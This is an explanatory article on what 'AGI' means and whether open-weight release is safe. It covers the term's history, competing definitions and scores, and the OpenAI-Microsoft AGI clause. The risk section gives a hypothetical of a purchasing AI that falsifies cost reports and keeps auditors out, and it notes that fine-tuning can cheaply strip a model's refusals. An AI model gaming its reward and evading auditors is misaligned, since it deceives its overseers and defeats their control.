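# Artificial General Intelligence: What the Term Means, and Whether It Can Be Developed Openly and Safely

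## Background: general intelligence, model weights and the risks at issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability, in contrast to a system that does one kind of task well. Beyond that, researchers disagree about how able a system must be to count as AGI, whether any existing system counts, and whether a developer could release one to the public without unacceptable danger. *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes AGI as a research goal with no agreed test. Companies are pursuing it anyway, and some have begun to announce it. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived or be close with its September 2026 model Astra.

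### Narrow and general AI

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example of narrow AI. It could only play chess, and engineers would have had to rebuild it to play draughts. Its narrowness also helped it win. Voss (2002) points out in *Essentials of general intelligence* that generality makes a system less efficient. By his account, Deep Blue would not have become champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

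A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is general in a way that Deep Blue was not. The same model can translate a letter, find the fault in a computer program and explain a tax rule, although its developers never wrote a separate program for each task. People disagree about whether this breadth amounts to general intelligence. Voss would not have accepted it as sufficient, because he held that a generally intelligent system must be able to acquire new knowledge and skills by itself and apply them, however many or few it starts with.

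Breadth also differs from level of ability. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together. Many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields, but the older usage did not imply that level of ability.

### Where the term came from

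AI research began with the goal of building a thinking machine, a goal several decades older than the term "artificial general intelligence". According to Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), the early projects that pursued this goal directly all failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to special-purpose systems.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper that Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would each allow a country to automate its military production, and that rivals of roughly equal strength would then feel pressed to arm first and perhaps to strike first. He defined advanced AGI as systems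 that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can stand in for a human mind in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain in design, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had not heard of the paper, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded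 DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he did not much love it but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing. That name implied that all other systems were weak, which seemed an unfair description of the chess computer Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used it for a different claim, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

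Voss's essay, a chapter for the book, was online by August 2002 and already used the new term. The book did not appear until November 2006. Its publisher's description says that it introduces a body of research nobody had yet named, which the editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, "christen" AGI. A workshop in 2006 drew about 40 researchers, by Wang's count, and annual conferences followed from 2008. Explaining his motives to Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that he wanted money and collaborators for his own projects, and that he had come to think many AI researchers privately held the same ambition but kept quiet to protect their reputations.

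Wang writes that many of these researchers saw AGI as the original "AI" with a "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the old label. They did not settle what the G meant. Goertzel conceded that "general" was a problematic word, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel offered a modest reading: an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, but it has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. Gubrud had defined AGI by the human work a system could take over, whereas Voss and Wang cared about what a system could learn. A machine might do well by one standard and badly by the other, and most later disputes about the definition stem from this difference.

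### Training, weights and fine-tuning

Nearly all current claims about AGI concern large language models, and the argument about openness is largely about these models' weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. A large model has many billions of them.

Training begins with random weights and a huge collection of text. The computer gives the model the beginning of a passage, say "The capital of France is", and the model calculates a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The usual measure of the model's error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. Using natural logarithms, the error is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2, and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. The computer uses calculus to find whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight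 would have reduced the error. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next passage. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

Predicting the next word is a narrow task in form, as chess is, but a model cannot reliably complete a sentence about France without some knowledge of geography, or a proof without some mathematics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues from this that language is a special case, a task so demanding that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher who also spoke to Musser, is unimpressed. He says a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet first. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason better.

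Training a model produces a file of numbers. The model can then run without the text it learned from. Someone who has the file, the comparatively short program that runs it and enough computing hardware has the whole model, and can copy it like any other file. Gubrud observed in 1997 that an intelligent machine could multiply without each copy going through twenty years of education.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of a trained model. It can use the procedure just described, but it starts from the finished weights and uses a much smaller set of chosen examples. After its main training, a model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers fine-tune it on good answers until it answers questions instead. They also train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. This later stage,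 called post-training, has become a main source of new abilities as well as a way to shape behaviour. Improvements increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news report on an international expert assessment of AI risks.

Fine-tuning a model usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, so a hospital can afford to adapt a general model to its own records. Someone who wants to remove the model's refusals can also do so cheaply, because the refusals are only a tendency that the weights produce, and further training can alter it.

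Who can do this depends on how people get access to the model. When someone uses a closed model through a company's service, the weights stay on computers that the company controls. The company can filter requests and answers, keep records, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. If it discovers a dangerous flaw, it can quickly change the model for every user. Some companies have also let customers fine-tune closed models by sending in examples, but the customers never receive the weights.

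Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them. Users can keep their questions on their own computers, which appeals strongly to hospitals and law firms. The developer cannot raise the price, withdraw the model or replace it without notice. It also cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them. It can publish a corrected version, but users can keep running the old one. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) reports that the expert assessment that heise online covered found misuse harder to prevent and trace, particularly with open-weight models.

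### Misuse and loss of control

People who call AGI dangerous may mean either of two different dangers. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, attributes the severe risks to AGI's expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals. The danger then depends largely on whose goals the system pursues.

Misuse means using an AI system for a harmful purpose. METR's examples include systems that give expert guidance on biological weapons, automate attacks on computer networks, or run campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The system may be working correctly in such cases, because the harm comes from what the user asks it to do.

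Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend and cannot stop. It can happen without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of purchasing, after training that rewarded it for low reported costs. The system might learn that falsifying the reports works better than finding cheaper suppliers, and that auditors are an obstacle. If it can also keep the auditors out, the company has lost control of it. METR also includes cases in which people gradually give up oversight without any resistance from the system.

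A precaution against one of these dangers may do nothing about the other. A perfectly obedient system would avoid the purchasing disaster, but it would also carry out a terrorist's instructions. A model that reliably refuses to discuss pathogens may still falsify accounts. The two dangers can also occur together, for instance if someone removes a system's safeguards and gives it a destructive aim, and it then ignores further orders.

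Open weights affect both risks. People whom a company would have turned away can use the system, and no single party can switch off every copy. Outsiders can also examine the model for hidden faults that its developer missed or chose not to disclose. AI may do other harm, such as causing widespread job loss, but such harms depend less on who holds the weights and have played a smaller part in the debate over release.

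### Why the two disputes meet

The claim "AGI must not be released openly" is too vague to accept or reject, because neither "AGI" nor "released openly" has a definite meaning yet.

Whether the ChatGPT of 2023 counts as AGI depends on the definition, even when people agree about what it could do. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five levels of AGI. The lowest, "Emerging", requires a system to match unskilled people across a broad range of non-physical tasks, and METR explains that ChatGPT qualifies at this level. METR itself reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. The ChatGPT of 2023 fell far short of that.

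The effect of the prohibition depends on which definition of AGI it uses. If the lowest grade on DeepMind's scale is enough, the prohibition comes years too late, because anyone can already download models more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, and nobody can retrieve the copies. If METR's standard applies, the prohibition would cover only far more powerful systems than those models. A person could consistently think the prohibition absurd under the first definition and urgent under the second.

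The phrase "released openly" is just as unclear, because a developer might publish a paper describing its methods, the code it used to train the model, or the weights. The paper and the code are most useful to those who can pay for their own training run, and very few organisations can pay for one for a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time). Published weights spare everyone that expense, but they still require hardware to run. The largest models need a lot of it, so not everyone who can download the weights can use them at home. Someone might therefore want the papers published but not the weights.

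A more definite claim is that no developer should publish the weights of a system that can carry out months of expert biological work without help. People will disagree about that too, but they can say what evidence would count, such as evidence of how much the system would add to what an attacker can already do and whether a few days of hostile fine-tuning would remove its refusals.

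## Definitions of AGI by the work a system can do

Gubrud defined AGI in 1997 by the human work it could take over, and the best-known current definition does the same. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to know what counts as success, but nearly every term in its definition of AGI leaves that open.

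### The terms of the charter definition

"Highly autonomous" excludes a program that drafts excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to direct it clause by clause. The charter does not say how long a system must be able to work alone, whereas METR's definition requires complicated projects that last for months. Other definitions drop the autonomy condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition close to OpenAI's but deliberately emphasises how well a system performs tasks over whether it pursues goals by itself.

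"Outperform" could mean beating the typical worker or the best one, and doing so on quality, speed or price. Sarma and colleagues set a lower bar, requiring only work "at or above human level". A system that matched accountants could replace them all, even if it didn't outperform any of them. OpenAI's own wording also varies. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work.

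Defining AGI by "economically valuable" work means that an ability counts only if it has market value. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), who reviewed nine definitions of AGI in *Position* before proposing their own, object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value. They concede that the market rewards both indirectly, for instance through the sale of novels or the success of a chief executive.

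It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Nurses, builders and cooks do economically valuable work, so on a literal reading AGI would need robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter does not specify half of what. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task and a system outperforms people at 60 of them, largely routine and badly paid ones that together account for 35% of all wages. The system is AGI if work is measured by the number of tasks, but not if it is measured by wages.

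Excluding physical work from the definition can reverse the second verdict. Suppose that physical tasks earn 40% of all wages and the system can do none of them. The remaining tasks then earn 60%, and the tasks the system can do, which earn 35% of all wages, account for 35/60 of that, or about 58%. The system counts as AGI again, although its abilities have not changed.

A job is a bundle of tasks, so a system that beats people at six out of ten tasks in every job still cannot do any job alone. Adopting the system can also change wages. If employers adopt it and the price of the 60 tasks it does better than people falls by nine tenths, those tasks drop from 35% of total wages to 3.5/(3.5 + 65), or about 5%. By a wage-based count, the system would then be further from AGI because employers had adopted it. A definition based on wages therefore has to specify which year's wages to use.

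### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a scale called "Levels of AGI". They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of mechanism, so an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. They do not require it to perform physical tasks, though they grant that being able to do so makes a system more general.

The scale measures performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The examples date from September 2023.

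| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level | A general system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistant Siri | None |
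| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The fourth level was originally called "Virtuoso", and some later literature still uses that name. From the second level up, the percentiles refer to people who have the skill. For example, a system rated Competent at translating Korean must do better than half of the people who can translate it, which is much harder than doing better than half of all adults.

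A general system's level is the minimum it achieves across most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was still Emerging in mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall. By the same rule, a model that programs better than 99% of programmers but does most other work like a novice is Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish each model's levels across different tasks, partly because the order in which abilities arrive may affect safety. For example, a system might become an expert in chemical engineering well before it can reason competently about ethics.

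Some of the disagreement between older definitions looks like a choice of level on this scale. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI, which corresponds to Emerging. Morris and colleagues think Competent fits most of the other definitions, but they put OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. That last placement is debatable, because "outperform" in the charter could mean doing better than the typical skilled worker, and a Competent system already does better than half of all skilled workers.

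The difficulty with "most" remains, because Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make up generality and decline to say what share of them a system must pass. They ask for a level of performance on "most" cognitive tasks in one place, but elsewhere they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people are not good at everything either. A system that was Competent at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the first standard but not the second. Morris and colleagues recommend a test to which examiners keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list in advance everything a general system might do, but they do not propose one themselves.

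Other researchers have criticised the scale's second axis, generality, as too coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues allow only "narrow" and "general". A system that handles all office work but no science has no obvious place between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer graded levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which has its own systems to rate. Google DeepMind has since described the scale as a first step, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

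The charter makes autonomy part of AGI. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people use a system. At the lowest level, people work without AI. At the next two levels, they use it as a tool, such as a grammar checker, or as a consultant that summarises documents on request. Above these, it becomes an equal collaborator, then an expert that leads the work while people guide it, and finally an agent that acts by itself. Greater ability makes the higher levels feasible but doesn't require anyone to choose them, so a hospital could use a superintelligent system purely as a consultant.

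When a model's weights are open, each user, rather than the developer, chooses how much autonomy to give it. Morris and colleagues associate full autonomy with the risk that a system pursues the wrong aims and the risk that power becomes concentrated. A system's AGI level alone is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous its release would be.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years a definition of AGI had legal force because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, depended on it. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The programmer Simon Willison collected this and later statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI also said that its board would determine when it had attained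 AGI, and that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in VentureBeat and Fortune (2024)).

Willison writes that the clause would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's published wording is narrower. It excludes the AGI system itself from those rights and does not mention withdrawing earlier models. Under either version, OpenAI's board alone could have denied Microsoft access to the most valuable product of a company in which Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

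"Most economically valuable work" is a poor basis for such a large decision, and the two companies reportedly added a profit figure. In December 2024, the news site The Information described an undisclosed 2023 agreement, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the summary Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and promised the excess to its nonprofit parent.

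The companies' announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 do not give this threshold, so the source for it is The Information's report. Accounts of that report differ. The Decoder describes a definition much like the charter's, with the profits as an additional condition, and says that the systems must generate the money. In the version that Willison quotes, the ability to generate it is enough. The difference might have mattered to a court, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. A requirement for actual profits would have put AGI many years away, however advanced the models became, whereas OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue that its systems were able to generate them.

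Profit is easier to check than the share of all human work a system can do, but it measures commercial success rather than ability. A company could earn $100 billion over the years from a narrow product, such as an unusually good system for placing advertisements, while a far more capable system might earn nothing in a price war.

The clause caused conflict between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to a press report that OODA Loop summarises. Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. Each side had a financial reason for its view, so their statements are weak evidence about how near AGI was.

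On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, because an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The agreement also reduced the effect of a declaration by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Verified AGI would still have ended the exclusivity of those rights, OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which was otherwise to last until 2030. Microsoft (2025) published matching terms. OpenAI's announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what definition of AGI they would apply.

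Neither chief executive seemed to think much of the milestone on which these payments depended. The Decoder notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that in February Nadella had dismissed claims of reaching it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The companies nevertheless kept the arrangement for the time being. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison, they confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

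Two months later they replaced it. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and the news site The Verge infer from the quoted phrase that the clause is no longer in force, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause.

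The inference is sound for the exclusivity and the revenue share, since neither now depends on AGI. But the announcement does not mention the confidential research methods, and it is unclear from the published terms whether a panel could still end Microsoft's access to them. The payments, at least, depended first on a board's judgement, then on a panel's, and finally on a date and a sum of money, which need no definition of AGI.

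### Two hard cases

Suppose a translation system costs $1 a document and a human translator charges $100. Critics say the system understands nothing and only reproduces patterns. It produces an unusable translation 10 times in 100, and the human does so twice. Switching to the system saves a customer $9,900 on 100 documents but adds eight unusable translations, so it is worthwhile unless each one costs the customer more than about $1,240. Most customers switch, which puts most translators out of work.

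The system has displaced translators without translating better than they do. Under the charter, it counts towards AGI only if "outperform" includes price. On the Levels scale, it would not even reach Competent if its translations were worse than those of half of professional translators. Job losses are therefore poor evidence of AGI. This would still be true if a hundred separate programs displaced people in a hundred occupations and no program could do another's work.

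The complaint about understanding is harder to assess. If a lack of understanding causes mistakes, say with an unfamiliar idiom, a broad enough test of performance will reveal it. If it never affects the work, it is irrelevant under definitions of this kind, and Morris and colleagues accept that consequence. But they also require a general system to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, which would exclude many systems that merely repeat what they have learned. The charter has no such requirement. Someone who thinks intelligence consists in understanding or learning will think the charter tests for the wrong thing, however carefully the tasks are counted.

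Suppose a system matches the best specialists in all non-physical work, at their speed, but costs $10,000 an hour to run, so hardly anyone uses it for work that a person will do for $100. Morris and colleagues would still call it AGI, because they hold that demonstrated ability should be enough. A definition based on actual profits would exclude it. So would the standard of 10% world economic growth, which METR lists among definitions based on economic effects and traces to Nadella. The charter could support either counting the system as AGI or excluding it.

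A system's ability is worth separating from its use, because law, custom and price affect whether people adopt a system but not what it can do. Sarma and colleagues likewise separate capability from deployment and from social transformation, and find that some apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from confusing the three. But a test of ability still needs a stated budget of time and money, which the Levels thresholds do not include. With unlimited computing, a crude program could solve many problems by trying every possible answer and checking each one, and few people would call that general intelligence.

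The expensive system is the more worrying of the two for safety, because a government that would never pay $10,000 an hour for translation might pay it for a few weeks of work on a weapon. A definition that required large profits or rapid growth would give no warning of that use.

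## Definitions of AGI by cognitive ability and by learning

Some researchers think the definition of AGI should not depend on economics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, rejects profit as a test and thinks counting displaced jobs is little better, because it mixes facts about wages and capital with facts about minds. The alternative is to measure the system's mental abilities or how well it learns.

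### Human intelligence tests as a yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It defines an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Marcus, who does not agree with all of it.

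They turn this into a measurement using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. The theory rests on factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Such a group suggests a shared underlying ability. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it.

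*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues chose their domains. They started from a standard list of sixteen broad abilities, left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
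|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding an unstated rule, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
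| Long-term memory retrieval | Naming many uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing a picture, rotating a shape mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The definition consists of task descriptions with sample questions, and anyone can test a system on the tasks and grade the results. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this over a fixed set of questions partly because a company that has seen the questions can train its model on them. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions and check whether the model still succeeds.

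GPT-5 lost points for speed because it was slow with pictures and sound, though it was quick at reading, writing and arithmetic. It produced ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding invented facts. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. It also scored zero for memory storage because its weights did not change after training, so it started afresh each session. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott think ordinary engineering can close all these gaps except memory storage, which they expect to need a breakthrough.

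In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is therefore for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its successors have no comparable official score. Hendrycks and colleagues had thought a score of 100% unlikely within the following year. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

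The percentages look more exact than they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the psychological theory is independent of the AI industry, but somebody still had to adapt the tests to machines, choose the weights and decide who certifies a pass. The treatment of memory shows how much these choices matter. The older list of sixteen abilities combines long-term storage and retrieval, while Hendrycks and colleagues split them into two domains, as recent versions of the theory do. If they had kept them together, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on the combined domain (the average of 0% and 40%) and 61% overall across nine domains.

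Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one reasonable choice among many and that graders may give different scores. They leave readers to judge whether a grader has been fair. They have a weaker answer to another complaint in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, that the definition does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform tasks on request. A system that answered every question perfectly but never started anything on its own could score 100%, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

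A deeper problem is that the theory was based on humans and may not fit machines. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so a psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few short tests. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that rarely occurs in people. Abilities may therefore vary differently among machines, and a high score on one test may predict much less about a model than about a person. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and they test many narrow abilities separately instead of inferring most of them from a few. Separate testing deals with the problem of prediction, but machines could still have important abilities or weaknesses that no human test was designed to find.

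### The trouble with averages

Suppose system A scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage, while system B scores 90% in all ten. Their averages are identical:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 and (10 × 90) / 10 = 90.

But an employer could teach B a new procedure on Monday and expect it to remember most of it on Friday. A would need the whole explanation again. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for any weakness, even the complete absence of an essential ability. He replaces it with the generalised mean. For domain scores s₁ to s₁₀ this is

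M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where the number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, until for very large negative p only the lowest score counts. At p = 0 the formula does not work as written, and Fourati uses its limit, the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.

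B scores 90% whatever the value of p. A scores 90% at p = 1, 81% at p = 1/2, about 25% at p = 0 and practically nothing at p = −1. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which comes to roughly 38% for A. Applied to the real models, his method lowers GPT-5 from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

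These results depend partly on the tiny number Fourati substitutes for zeros, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The 25% for A assumes a substitute of one-millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. With one-hundredth it would be 63%, although the system's memory would not be noticeably different.

Fourati defends the lower scores by comparing them with results on difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, and these results are closer to GPT-5's lower score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its result on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two models, each compared with a different test, are too few to show that his measure tracks anything real.

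His argument from human psychology is stronger, but it doesn't settle the matter either. He writes that people with a severe deficit in one faculty usually have wider problems. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test two years later, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Whether a system with no long-term memory counts as AGI depends on whether the term refers to the ability to think or the ability to manage independently.

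Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection to averaging. They describe a system that scores 90% overall with no memory storage as having a form of amnesia, warn that the total score could mislead, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside it. Their definition of AGI requires a score of 100%, so neither A nor B would qualify, and averaging distorts only the measure of how close a system is to AGI.

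### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes its own list of ten faculties, without a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list omits mathematics and speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as separate domains. The DeepMind researchers would still measure speed, but it fits poorly as a mental faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

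Measurement would have three stages. Evaluators first give a system many tasks for each faculty, varying the format and difficulty. The tasks stay private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished secondary school. DeepMind's Levels of AGI sets a higher standard by comparing systems with skilled adults. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. They also estimate the uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

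The DeepMind researchers' complaint about earlier tests, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, is that they do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own method has yet to produce any results. The profiles they published in March 2026 belong to hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests barely exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* together with a public competition to build the missing tests. It had a prize pool of $200,000, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

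Kahn takes the proposal to mean that an AGI must at least match the median person in all ten faculties. The researchers do not set a pass mark, but they say that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten (1/2 multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities are related, so the real share is larger, but still less than half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and yet be as broadly able as most of the people in the sample.

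DeepMind also differs from Hendrycks and colleagues on whether workarounds should count. A model without lasting memory can keep notes in the text it reads at the start of every session, and a model that invents facts can look facts up online instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as evidence of the missing ability. They argue that rereading ever longer notes takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

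The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, care about what a system accomplishes, not how. They would test the complete system, including any built-in tools, since companies often do not reveal how the parts fit together. They admit that this creates a difficulty, because a history test measures searching rather than memory if the system can search the internet. At the very least, they say, the people it is compared with must have the same tools.

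If note-taking fails on long projects, a long enough project will show that, so workarounds need not be ruled out in advance. The reason to test the underlying ability separately is practical, since a question about yesterday's conversation takes a minute, while a project lasting several weeks is a slow and expensive test.

### Intelligence across all environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel and is among the authors of DeepMind's framework, had earlier tried to define intelligence without referring to people at all. With the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, he described it informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a phrase that Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, quotes. Legg and Hutter turned the phrase into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

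Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is a rule that chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far. An environment μ responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, as a game responds to a move with a new position and some points. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

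K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, measures the environment's complexity. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its rewards.

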